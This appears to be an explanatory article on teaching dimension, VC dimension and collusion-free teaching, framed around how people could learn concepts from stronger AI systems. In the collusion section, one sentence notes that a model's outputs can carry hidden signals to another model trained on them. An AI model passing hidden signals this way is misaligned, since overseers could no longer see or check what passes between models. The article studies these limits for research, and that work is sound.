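# Formal limits on transferring concepts from a stronger learner to a weaker one

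## What it means to teach a concept to a weaker learner

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much data a learner needs to learn a rule correctly. Most of its theorems are about learners that receive data nobody has selected for them. A smaller group, dating from around 1990, is about teaching. In this setting, a teacher who already knows the rule picks examples so that another learner can arrive at the same rule after seeing as few of them as possible.

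These theorems matter in practice because AI systems now produce results that people cannot follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed it within a day, but mathematicians could not read it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But a month earlier, human experts had managed to make sense of an AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

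If a system has learned something that its overseers have not, how much of it can they learn from the system, and how many examples do they need?

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the AI researcher Donald Michie set a standard in 1988 that he called ultra-strong machine learning, which requires a machine to communicate what it learned to people so that they can use it correctly. A persuasive explanation alone does not show that they have learned it. The mathematical theory uses a similar test, in which a learner has learned a rule when it labels every new case the way the rule does.

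### Concepts, classes and teaching sets

In this theory, a *concept* is a rule that labels every possible case yes or no. Formally, it is a function from a domain X to {0,1}, where 1 means yes. If the domain is the numbers 1 to 4, "is at least 3" is a concept, with the labels no, no, yes, yes, and "is even" is another. There are 2⁴ = 16 concepts on this domain, since each number can have either label. This definition is narrow, and a strategy for proving theorems does not obviously fit it. But much knowledge does fit when phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a given move is the best one in a given chess position.

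A learner usually considers only some of the conceivable rules, and the set of concepts it treats as possible is its *concept class*. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example, in which the domain is a space of medical images and the class is everything that a neural network of some fixed design can compute. For a smaller example, suppose the domain is the numbers 1 to 4 and the learner is certain that the rule is a threshold, "is at least t", where t is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Its class then contains four concepts and excludes "is even".

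A concept is *consistent* with labelled examples if it gives each example the same label. If the learner sees that 1 is a no and 4 is a yes, the thresholds 2, 3 and 4 are consistent with both examples, and only the threshold 1 is ruled out. A *version-space learner* keeps every concept consistent with the examples so far, so it keeps those three thresholds. If it then sees that 2 is a no, it keeps 3 and 4, and if it also sees that 3 is a yes, it keeps only 3.

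The examples about 1 and 4 turn out to have been a waste. "2 is a no" and "3 is a yes" do the whole job between them, and they form a *teaching set* for "is at least 3": labelled examples with which exactly one concept in the class is consistent. The *teaching dimension* (TD) of a concept is the size of its smallest teaching set. For "is at least 3" it is two. For "is at least 1" it is one, because "1 is a yes" already excludes every other threshold. The teaching dimension of a whole class is that of its hardest concept:

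TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |S| : S is a teaching set for c }

For the four thresholds, that number is two. The definition comes from Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, and independently from Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano. Recent work such as *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) uses it unchanged. Goldman and Kearns required a teaching set to work on *any* learner that stays consistent with its examples. This was meant to rule out collusion, in which the teacher and learner agree beforehand on a code and the examples only encode the concept's name.

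The *VC dimension* (VCD), named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how hard a class is to learn from random examples. It is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The four thresholds can label any single number from 1 to 3 either yes or no (4 is always a yes), but they can never label a smaller number yes and a larger one no, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals ("is between a and b") can give two numbers all four combinations of labels, but they cannot label three numbers in increasing order yes, no, yes, so their VC dimension is 2. Neither measure can substitute for the other, since Goldman and Kearns built classes in which the teaching dimension far exceeds the VC dimension and others in which it is smaller.

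### One threshold, learned three ways

A larger domain shows how much depends on who picks the examples. Suppose the domain is the integers from 1 to 1,000,000, the possible concepts are the million thresholds on them, and the target is "is at least 370,000". The learner knows only that the rule is a threshold.

A teacher who knows that the target threshold is 370,000 can teach it with two examples, 369,999 labeled "no" and 370,000 labeled "yes". The first rules out every threshold up to 369,999, and the second rules out every threshold above 370,000. Each example rules out thresholds on only one side of the target, so both are needed unless the target is at an end of the range, where one is enough. Two examples are enough however large the range is.

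Without a teacher, the learner can still find the threshold if it is allowed to ask for the label of any integer. Its best strategy is to halve the range with each question. It first asks about 500,000, and a yes means the threshold is at most 500,000. If the answer is then no for 250,000 and yes for 375,000, 125,000 candidates remain. After 20 questions, only one is left. No strategy can guarantee finding the threshold in 19 questions, because 19 yes-or-no answers can come out in only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways, fewer than the million possible thresholds.

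The gap between 20 and 2 is an instance of a general result. A learner choosing its own questions gains at most one bit of information per round in expectation, while a teacher who knows the target has no such limit. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) checks this for learners of preferences. In the threshold case, singling out one candidate in a million takes 19.9 bits. The teacher's first example leaves 630,001 candidates, which supplies about 0.7 bits, and the second supplies the other 19.3. A learner can never identify the target with fewer questions than there are examples in the smallest teaching set, because, as Goldman and Kearns observed, the questions that identify it and their answers together form a teaching set.

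That leaves the learner that nobody helps and that cannot ask. It receives integers drawn at random, each equally likely, with their correct labels. Such a learner can always be unlucky, so the guarantee has to be looser: with high probability, the learner's rule is approximately right. This is the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) standard. Write ε for the share of wrong labels one is willing to tolerate and δ for the tolerated chance of doing worse than that. Wortman Vaughan (2011) proved in *Introduction to the PAC Model* that for thresholds

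m ≥ (1/ε) ln(2/δ)

random examples are enough. Her proof is short, and it works the same way on the integers. Set ε at 1%, which is 10,000 integers. Consider the 10,000 integers just below the target threshold and the 10,000 from the threshold upwards. If the sample includes at least one integer from each group, the learner's threshold has to fall between those two, and it mislabels fewer than 10,000 integers. A single draw misses a given group with probability 0.99, so m draws all miss it with probability 0.99ᵐ, which is at most e^(−0.01m). The chance of missing one group or the other is then at most 2e^(−0.01m). To push that down to 5% takes 369 draws. For an error of 0.1% it takes 3,689.

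| Who picks the examples | Up to 1% of labels wrong | Up to 0.1% wrong | None wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (enough for 95% confidence) | 369 | 3,689 | about 3.7 million |
| The learner, by asking | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| A teacher who knows the target | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1. The number of random examples grows like 1/ε and the number of questions like log(1/ε), while the teacher needs two examples whatever the value of ε.

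The teacher reduces the number of examples but not the number of bits. Naming the integer 370,000 takes about 20 bits, so the teacher's message is no shorter than the learner's 20 answers. The number of examples is the right thing to count when each one takes the learner time and attention, as it does for a person studying chess positions. It is less obviously the right measure when one computer sends data to another.

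### Ways of being weaker

The learner in the threshold example lacked knowledge but not ability. A learner can be weaker than its teacher in three ways, each with different consequences.

A weaker learner may *represent fewer concepts*. A learner that can represent only thresholds can never learn "is even", whatever it is shown. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) models this problem mathematically in neural networks. A small student network trains on the outputs of a teacher network that relies on a feature the student cannot represent. The training fails, even though nothing is wrong with the teacher itself.

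A weaker learner may *compute less*. Many people know what a prime number is but could not tell at a glance whether 8,250,715,087,503 is one. They have the concept but cannot apply it quickly. (The number is not prime, because its digits add up to 51 and so it is divisible by 3. The right trick can make up for a lot of missing computation.) Limited memory also counts as computing less. Juba and Williams, in *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners* (2013), studied learners that can store only a fixed number of bits about what they have learned. They proved that if such a learner can learn a concept at all, some fairly short sequence of examples tailored to that learner will teach it.

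A learner may also be weaker because it *knows less beforehand*, which leaves more possibilities open. A learner that knows the rule is a threshold needs two examples, but one that thinks any rule on the million integers is possible needs all million labels, because each integer it has not seen could still have either label.

Lacking concepts and lacking prior knowledge have opposite effects on the number of examples a learner needs. The two are easy to confuse because the formal model uses a single set, the concept class, both for what a learner can represent and for what it has not yet ruled out. A learner with fewer concepts has a smaller class, and any examples that eliminate every rival to the target in a large class also do so in a smaller class contained in it. This learner therefore needs no more examples than a richer one for the concepts it has, but no number of examples will teach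 it the others. A learner with less prior knowledge has a larger class because it has ruled out less. It can still learn the target, but it may need far more examples.

It is an open question which of these describes people facing an advanced AI system. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) distinguish three sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people do not yet have. They set computing power aside and looked for teachable ideas in AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself the game. The four grandmasters who studied the results got better at finding its moves, which is evidence that, at least in chess, some of the gap is due to prior knowledge. But some concepts may matter to what a machine does and still be beyond human understanding. *A Mathematical Philosophy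 of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these "alien concepts". It also sets out the opposing conjecture, that people could understand whatever such a machine knows if they had enough time, good explanations and memory aids. If that conjecture is true, people are short of computation and background knowledge but not of concepts.

### Two directions of transfer

So far the stronger party has done the teaching, as when a system explains itself to a person, or in *distillation*, where engineers train one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. A weaker party can also supervise a stronger one, as people do when they correct an AI system that is better than they are at the task. Researchers imitate this by having a small, well-behaved model label the training data for a larger and more capable one. *BIRD* (2025) places this approach within the wider search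 for ways to oversee advanced models when human feedback is scarce.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) treats teaching from machines to people and from people to machines as one problem of communication. People and machines have different concepts, so people need to learn some of the machine's and also to get their own across. The two directions need different theorems, however. Theorems about teaching sets assume that the teacher knows the target concept and labels every example correctly. That is a reasonable idealisation when the stronger party teaches, and the difficulty then lies with the learner. A weak supervisor may not know the right answers, so some of its labels will be wrong, and the student does well only if it does not copy them faithfully. Theorems about teaching sets do not cover that case.

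### Two assumptions in the classical model

The teaching dimension assumes that the target lies in the learner's class. Suppose a teacher tries to convey "is even" to the learner that has only the four thresholds on the numbers 1 to 4. The examples "1 is a no" and "2 is a yes" rule out every threshold except "is at least 2". The next true example, "3 is a no", rules that out too, so no threshold fits all three examples. Even the best threshold gets one of the four numbers wrong.

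Learning theorists call the case where the target is in the learner's class *realizable*, and the case where it may not be *agnostic*. In the agnostic case, the learner aims only to come close to the best concept in its class. For a class of VC dimension d and an error tolerance ε, the number of random examples needed grows roughly like d/ε when the target is in the class. When it is not, the number can grow like d/ε², a hundredfold difference at a tolerance of 1%. For some classes this is unavoidable even if every label is correct, according to a 2014 result that Ben-David and colleagues build on. Work on weak supervisors also often assumes a realizable target. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises this assumption and does not make it.

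The classical model also assumes that the learner makes no mistakes when it checks a concept against an example. People and language models do make such mistakes, as Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) point out in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*. If a version-space learner wrongly decides that the right concept clashes with an example, it discards that concept and never gets it back. If each check has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the right concept has a 98% chance of surviving the teacher's two examples, an 82% chance of surviving 20 questions, and about a 2.5% chance of surviving 369 random examples.

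## Counting the examples a concept needs

When both assumptions hold and the class is small, you can work out by hand how many examples a concept needs. Suppose a teacher wants to convey the rule "is even" for the numbers 1 to 6, and the learner knows that the rule is one of the six in the table below. The table gives the labels under each rule (1 for yes, 0 for no) and, for the other five rules, the numbers whose labels differ from those under "is even".

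| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Differs from "is even" on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is even | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| is prime | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| is at least 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 5 |
| is a multiple of 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| is a square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 6 |
| divides 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 3, 4 |

An example rules out a rival only if it comes from that rival's list, so a teaching set is any set of numbers that includes at least one from every list. No single number is on all five lists, but 2 is on three of them and 4 is on the other two. The examples "2 is a yes" and "4 is a yes" are therefore enough, and the teaching dimension of "is even" is two. The same procedure gives two for each of the other rules, so the teaching dimension of the class is also two.

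Concepts in the same class can differ far more than this. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) includes a table of 13 concepts on five cases. One of these concepts needs a single example, and another needs all five.

### Finding the smallest set

The hitting-set problem is to find the fewest items that include at least one from every list. In *Teachability in Computational Learning*, Shinohara and Miyano (1990), who called teaching sets "keys", showed that this problem gets no easier when the lists come from a teaching problem. Any collection of lists can be turned into a teaching problem by treating each list as the yes cases of one concept and making the target the rule that labels everything no. Each rival then differs from the target on exactly the items in its own list, so a smallest teaching set for the target is a smallest hitting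 set for the lists. The teaching problem is therefore NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every instance would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists. Goldman and Kearns reached the same conclusion by a similar route, and found that the problem stays NP-hard even if no case is a yes for more than three concepts.

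Trying every possible set soon becomes impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 cases out of 1,000. The usual substitute is the greedy method, which always takes the case that rules out the most remaining rivals, but it can choose more cases than necessary. Suppose there are six rivals, A to F. One case rules out A, B and C, another rules out D, E and F, a third rules out A, B, D and E, and every other case rules out at most one rival. The smallest teaching set consists of the two cases that rule out three rivals each. The greedy method starts with the case that rules out four, then needs two more to rule out C and F, so it uses three cases in total.

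The greedy method's teaching set cannot be very much larger than the smallest one, though. If the smallest teaching set has k examples, together they hit every list, so at each stage at least one of them hits at least 1/k of the remaining lists. The greedy choice hits at least as many. Starting from m rivals, at most m(1 − 1/k)ᵗ therefore remain after t steps. None remain once that number falls below 1, which happens by the time t exceeds k ln m. With a million rivals and a smallest teaching set of five examples, the greedy method never uses more than 62.

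The search is harder when the learner makes mistakes, because the teacher must also consider how likely each set of examples is to succeed. Telle and colleagues give algorithms for six versions of this problem. The learner must either identify the concept or just use it, and the teacher optimises the number of examples, the accuracy of the result or the probability of success. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can be substantially faster than theirs.

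All of this assumes that someone can write out the table. For most interesting classes nobody can, and the teacher has only a short description of each concept. Goldman and Kearns asked whether finding the best examples could be hard for a natural class of that kind. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that it is hard for rules that draw two flat boundaries through space and accept only the points on the correct side of both. Infinite classes are harder still. Beros, Gao and Zilles (2016), in *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models*, proved that for families of sets of whole numbers that a computer program can list, no algorithm can always decide whether a given finite set of examples is a teaching set, let alone the smallest one.

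### Standard classes

For many classes a short argument replaces the search.

Suppose at most one of n cases is a yes. The class then contains n concepts with a single yes each, plus the concept "never". One example is enough to teach "only case 7", but "never" needs all n, because each of the other concepts differs from it on just one case, and that case is different for each concept. Similarly, one crash proves that a program can crash, but proving by example that it cannot would require running it on every input. Lee, Servedio and Wan point out in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* that many interesting classes contain "never" and all the concepts with a single yes, and that the hardest concept in any such class requires the entire domain. With an agreed teaching order, no concept in the class described here needs more than one example.

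The class of *all functions on n bits* contains every way of labelling the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. As with the learner that allowed any rule on the million integers, every concept needs an example for every input, 2ⁿ in all.

*Parities on n bits.* A parity rule picks out some of the n positions and answers yes if an odd number of them hold a 1. A teacher can show the n strings that contain a single 1, and the label of each one reveals whether that position counts. Fewer than n examples never suffice, since each example cuts the set of remaining parities exactly in half or leaves it as it was, and there are 2ⁿ to begin with. Goldman and Kearns proved a more general version of this, for any class in which combining two concepts by "exactly one of them says yes" gives another concept in the class. For such a class, any case on which the target differs from at least one surviving rival eliminates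 at least half of the survivors. A teacher with no plan at all therefore finishes within about log₂|C| examples. (This holds for version-space learners; networks trained by gradient descent can have great trouble with parities.)

A conjunction is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "switch 1 is off, switch 2 is on and switch 5 is on". With five switches, a teacher can convey this rule in five examples. Two are labelled "yes" because they satisfy all three conditions. One has switches 3 and 4 off and the other has them on, which shows that those two switches do not matter. The other three examples are labelled "no", and each breaks just one condition. Goldman and Kearns showed that a conjunction of r conditions on n switches takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if every switch matters.

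Their proof that fewer examples are not enough first considers a teacher who gives only r − 1 noes. Each no breaks at least one of the target's conditions. A conjunction of one such condition per no fits every example but omits at least one of the target's conditions, so the learner cannot exclude it. With only one yes, the learner also cannot exclude a longer rule that requires an irrelevant switch to be in the position it had in that example. A rule with three conditions on 100 switches therefore needs exactly five examples, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings. This result requires leaving "never" out of the class. A conjunction that specifies all the switches has exactly one yes, so adding "never" would create the same problem as in "at most one yes", and the teaching dimension would rise to 2ⁿ.

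"Between 18 and 24 degrees and between 40 and 60 per cent humidity" describes an *axis-aligned box*, in this case a rectangle on a grid of temperatures and humidities. A teacher can label two opposite corners "yes" and a point just outside each of the four sides "no". Each side needs its own "no" because a point outside one side doesn't rule out a box that extends past another. This takes six examples, or 2 + 2d in d dimensions, however fine the grid is.

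The table below compares these classes, along with thresholds, on domains of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. The cases are points on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid for boxes and 20-bit strings for the other classes. The second column gives log₂|C|, the number of bits needed to name one concept in the class.

| Class | Bits to name a concept | VC dimension | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 20 | 1 | 2 |
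| At most one yes | 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Parities | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Conjunctions | 32 | 20 | 21 |
| Boxes | 38 | 4 | 6 |
| All functions | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Three of the classes have about a million concepts each, but their teaching dimensions are 2, 20 and 1,048,576. The number of examples a concept needs depends less on how many rivals it has than on where they differ from it. Two examples are enough to rule out all the rivals of a threshold. Each example rules out at most one rival of "never", because no two of them differ from it on the same example.

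### Two measures that can come apart

"At most one yes" also shows how far the teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension. No concept in the class labels two cases yes, so the VC dimension is 1 however many cases there are. A learner given random examples does well here because it is allowed a small error, so a rule that is wrong about one case in a million is nearly perfect. The teacher's task is harder only because the learner has to get every case right.

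With infinitely many cases, the gap can be infinite. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, give the example of thresholds on the rational numbers, with one concept, "is smaller than q", for each rational q. The VC dimension is again 1, but no concept in the class has a finite teaching set, because another rational threshold always lies between q and the nearest example below it, and that threshold fits the same examples.

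The VC dimension can also be much larger than the teaching dimension. Goldman and Kearns showed this with a class in which each concept has its own identifying case. With eight concepts, numbered 0 to 7, the domain has eight identifying cases and three extra ones. Concept 5 labels identifying case 5 yes and the other seven no, and it labels the three extra cases with 5 in binary: yes, no, yes. Together, the eight concepts label the extra cases in all eight possible ways, so the VC dimension is 3. Yet the single example "identifying case 5 is a yes" is enough to identify concept 5. With 2²⁰ concepts, the same construction has a VC dimension of 20 and a teaching dimension of 1. That is the largest VC dimension possible for a class of that size, because a class that can label d cases in every way has at least 2ᵈ concepts, so the VC dimension of a finite class C is at most log₂|C|.

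The tags show that the choice of domain can matter as much as the choice of class. Enlarging the class never makes a concept easier to teach, whereas enlarging the domain never makes it harder and may make it easier, since one informative example may replace many less informative ones.

### The counting limit

However clever the teacher, a few examples can distinguish only so many concepts. Suppose every concept in a class on N cases has a teaching set of at most k examples. Two concepts can never share a teaching set, because only one concept is consistent with it. So the class has no more concepts than there are sets of at most k labelled examples. There are C(N,i) ways to choose i cases and 2ⁱ ways to label them, which gives

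|C| ≤ Σ C(N,i) · 2ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

For N = 1,000,000 and k = 20 the sum is about 2³⁵⁸, so twenty examples from a million cases can convey at most about 358 bits. Choosing one case in a million and labelling it takes 20.9 bits, so a sequence of 20 examples can carry 419 bits. But a set has no order, so the 20! ≈ 2⁶¹ possible orders of the same examples count only once, which removes 61 bits.

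Shinohara and Miyano had already proved a looser version, |C| ≤ (2N)ᵏ, which allows 419 bits here. It applies more widely, to any one fixed learner, even one that has agreed on a secret code with the teacher. This is because the same examples in the same order always lead a fixed learner to the same answer. Samei, Semukhin and colleagues later proved a stricter bound for teaching in an agreed order, in *Sauer's Bound for a Notion of Teaching Complexity* (2012). It is analogous to a classical bound on the size of classes with a small VC dimension. It also covers ordinary teaching sets, where it removes the factor 2ⁱ from the sum and lowers the limit from 358 bits to 338.

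The limit is severe for large classes. If a class on a million cases contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ concepts, so that naming one takes 10,000 bits, at least one of them needs 785 examples or more. Almost all the concepts need more than 700 examples, since fewer than one in 2⁹⁵⁰ has a teaching set that small.

A similar argument applies to a single concept. Its shortest description is the shortest computer program that produces its labels. A learner and the 20 examples that teach it the concept together form such a program. If the shortest description is much longer than the learner's program plus 419 bits, no set of 20 examples can teach that learner the concept.

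The learner's own program matters in that sum because it includes everything the learner already knows. A concept that takes a million bits to describe from scratch can be taught with one example if the learner has already narrowed the possibilities down to two. Whether a concept is within reach therefore depends on how much of its description the learner is missing, rather than on the description's total length.

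A short description doesn't guarantee easy teaching either. In the table above, naming "never" takes only 20 bits, but teaching it takes over a million examples. Servedio found the same problem in a class of more practical interest, small formulas that combine yes-or-no variables using only AND and OR. For some of these formulas, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. This result answered another question Goldman and Kearns had left open.

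The limit is also weak when a single case can carry a lot of information. If each case is a real number, N is infinite and so is the sum. For example, the class of concepts "equals r", one for every real number r, has infinitely many members, but each can be taught with the single example "r is a yes". Long documents have almost the same effect, since a one-megabyte text can carry eight million bits. So the theorem limits what a small number of *small* examples can convey. With large examples, the constraint is how much of each one the learner can take in, which the number of examples doesn't measure.

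### Easy concepts and averages

The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples its hardest concept needs. The easiest concept in a finite class C needs at most log₂|C|, by a short proof that Moran and colleagues recall. Choosing any case on which the concepts disagree, and keeping only the concepts that give it the less common label, leaves at most half of them. Repeating this until one concept is left takes at most log₂|C| examples, which form a teaching set for that concept. In the class of six rules at the start of this section, some rule therefore needs at most two examples. For the class of all functions on n bits, the bound is 2ⁿ, which is exactly the number every concept there needs.

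The procedure selects the concept, so it does not help a teacher who wants to convey a particular one, but it gives a starting point to a teacher who plans to go through a whole class of concepts. If the VC dimension d is small, the easiest concept needs even fewer examples. Moran and colleagues proved a bound that, for fixed d, grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of |C|. Later researchers removed the dependence on class size and lowered the bound to the order of d². It was still open in 2025 whether the bound could be lowered further. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) proved limits on what the greedy construction behind the d² bound can achieve.

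The average number of examples a concept needs can also be much lower than the worst case. In "at most one yes", n concepts need one example each and only "never" needs n, so the average is 2n/(n + 1), which is less than two. Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues, in *Witness sets for families of binary vectors*, proved that for any class C the average is at most of the order of √|C|, or about 2,000 examples at most for a million concepts.

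They also showed that some classes come close to this. Their construction uses a finite geometry in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. One such geometry has 10,303 points and 10,303 lines, with 102 points on each line and 102 lines through each point. Each line is a concept, and so is each single point. Two yeses identify a line. Identifying a single point takes 103 examples, a yes for the point itself and a no for another point on each of the 102 lines through it, because no two of those lines share a second point. The average is 52.5 because half of the concepts are very easy to teach and the other half are hard.

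Classes that look practical can need far fewer examples on average. Lee and colleagues studied rules of the form "all of these conditions hold, or all of those, or ...", with at most s alternatives on n yes-or-no variables. They proved that if no conditions are negated and s is not too large, these rules need an average of at most s(n + 5) examples. With 300 variables and up to 11 alternatives, this is 3,355 examples, while the hardest rule in the class needs at least 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion. The average is so much lower because nearly all rules in the class use all 11 alternatives, so the learner cannot add another. If a rule has only 10, the learner can add one more, and the teacher has to exclude every extra alternative that might apply to some tiny part of the domain. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the average is at most of the order of n² for rules that a single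 artificial neuron can compute by comparing a weighted sum of n inputs with a threshold.

These averages are less reassuring than they look because they give every concept equal weight, and the concepts a teacher wants to convey are not a random draw from the class. In "at most one yes", the hard concept is the simplest one. Among rules with alternatives, the hard ones use fewer alternatives than the learner allows for. If people mostly want to learn simple rules from a rich class, the worst case may be closer to their situation than the average.

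Sometimes a single concept makes a class hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns proved that if a class has a teaching dimension of |C| − k, then removing one particular concept reduces it to k or less. If the teaching dimension is |C| − 1, each remaining concept can be taught with one example. They suggested teaching the hard concept by first teaching a neighbouring one and then listing the cases on which the two differ. For example, a teacher could convey "never" by teaching "only case 7" and then adding that case 7 is an exception. But a version-space learner discards "never" once case 7 is labelled yes, so the method works only if teacher and learner have agreed beforehand that a later message may correct an earlier one.

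## How shared assumptions reduce the number of examples

A learner that knows a helpful teacher chose its examples can conclude more from them than a version-space learner, which ignores how they were chosen. Suppose the learner has to find a threshold between 1 and 1,000,000 and sees only that 370,000 is a positive example. Every threshold up to 370,000 fits, but a teacher who wanted to convey a lower one would have shown a lower number. The learner can therefore settle on 370,000 after one example instead of two.

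This works only if the teacher follows the same convention. If the teacher meant 370,000 as a typical yes, the learner gets the threshold wrong. The wrong threshold still fits the evidence, and a further example, such as "200,000 is a yes", moves it in the right direction.

### Evidence and codes

If teacher and learner can agree on a code in advance, a single example can be enough to identify a rule. For instance, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits and the same number of parity rules on them, so teacher and learner could number both lists and let string number i stand for rule number i. The learner would then need one example, without its label, where a version-space learner needs 20. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) gives an agreement of this kind as its example of collusion. Collusion is also a practical concern, since one model's outputs can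 carry hidden signals to another model that trains on them.

There is no generally accepted definition of collusion. Part of the difficulty, as Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preference-based Teaching*, is that any learner that recovers a concept exactly could be said to decode a message. Most researchers use a rule that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. The teacher's examples must have true labels, and further true examples must not change the learner's mind. Write T(c) for the examples that the teacher uses for concept c, and L(S) for the concept that the learner infers from a set of examples S. The rule then requires that

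L(S) = c whenever S contains T(c) and c is consistent with S.

*Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains that a learner should not abandon a concept when the data support it even more strongly than before.

The numbered lists break this requirement. Suppose the learner sees strings 5 and 9 with their labels, and parity rules 5 and 9 both fit. The set contains the example for rule 5 and another example that fits it, so the learner must infer rule 5. By the same reasoning it must infer rule 9, but it can infer only one. Such conflicts are common because any two parity rules agree on half of all strings.

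The Goldman–Mathias rule is weaker than Goldman and Kearns's requirement that a teaching set work on every consistent learner. It lets a teacher rely on how one particular learner picks a concept, provided that the learner still picks the same concept after seeing more correct examples.

### Teaching in an agreed order

Sandra Zilles and colleagues introduced *recursive teaching*, in which teacher and learner both carry out the same procedure before teaching starts. They find the concepts in the class that have the smallest teaching sets, record those sets and remove the concepts. The remaining concepts may then need fewer examples, because each has to be distinguished from fewer others. Teacher and learner repeat these steps until no concepts remain. The *recursive teaching dimension* (RTD) is the size of the largest teaching set they recorded.

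For "at most one yes" on n cases, this takes two rounds. The first removes the n concepts with a single yes, which need one example each. Only "never" is left for the second, and it needs no examples because there are no other concepts to rule out. The teaching dimension of the class is n, but its RTD is 1. A learner that sees "7 is a yes" infers "only case 7", and one that sees nothing infers "never". If it then learns that 12 is a no, it still infers "never", as the Goldman–Mathias rule requires. Similarly, a silent smoke alarm indicates that there is no fire only to someone who knows it would otherwise sound.

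The reduction is often smaller. In the class of 13 concepts on five cases that Mansouri and Zilles tabulate, one concept needs all five examples at first. It needs four after the easiest concept is removed, and three after four more are removed. The RTD of that class is 3.

An agreed order cannot help if every concept in a class is hard to teach. Whichever concept goes first has to be told apart from all the others, so the RTD is at least the teaching dimension of the easiest concept. The same argument applies to every smaller class contained in the original one. Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, showed that the worst of these smaller classes determines the RTD exactly:

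RTD(C) = max over C′ ⊆ C of min over c in C′ of TD(c, C′),

where TD(c, C′) is the number of examples needed to tell c apart from the rest of C′. Every parity rule on 20 bits needs 20 examples, so the RTD of that class is 20, the same as its teaching dimension.

The procedure also fails on some simple infinite classes, because it needs an easy concept to start with. In the class of intervals [0, a] with 0 ≤ a < 1, no concept has a finite teaching set, so the RTD is infinite. *Preference-based teaching*, which Gao and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem. The teacher and learner agree on which concepts the learner prefers to which others, with no circular preferences. The teacher then gives examples that rule out every other concept, except those the learner prefers less than the target, and the learner picks the concept it most prefers among those that fit the examples. If the learner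 prefers shorter intervals, a single example showing that a is in the interval is enough to teach [0, a], because it rules out every shorter interval.

Preference-based teaching satisfies the Goldman–Mathias rule because further true examples can rule out other concepts but never the target, so the learner still prefers the target among the concepts that remain. For finite classes, it needs exactly as many examples as recursive teaching, because the learner most prefers the concepts that recursive teaching removes last.

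A learner that prefers narrow concepts can be taught with fewer examples. To teach a box in d dimensions, the teacher shows two opposite corners, both labelled yes, and the learner picks the smallest box that contains them. Two examples are enough for any d, whereas a version-space learner needs 2 + 2d. A conjunction also takes two examples, both labelled yes, which agree on every switch that matters and differ on all the others. Of the rules that fit both examples, the learner picks the one with the most conditions.

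Gao and colleagues also proved that six examples are enough to teach any rule that divides space with one flat boundary, in any number of dimensions. The counting limit does not rule this out, because each example is a point whose real-number coordinates can hold unlimited information.

### The fewest examples the rule allows

Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how much shared assumptions can reduce the number of examples without collusion. Suppose the teacher assigns a set of true examples to every concept. Two concepts *clash* if each fits the other's examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that some learner can use the assignment and obey the Goldman–Mathias rule exactly when no two concepts clash.

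To prove this, suppose two concepts clash. Both then fit the combined set of their examples, and because that set contains the examples for each, the rule would force the learner to infer both concepts at once. If no concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits everything it has seen and whose assigned examples are all among what it has seen. There can't be two such concepts, because each would fit the other's examples, so they would clash. Extra true examples therefore don't change the answer.

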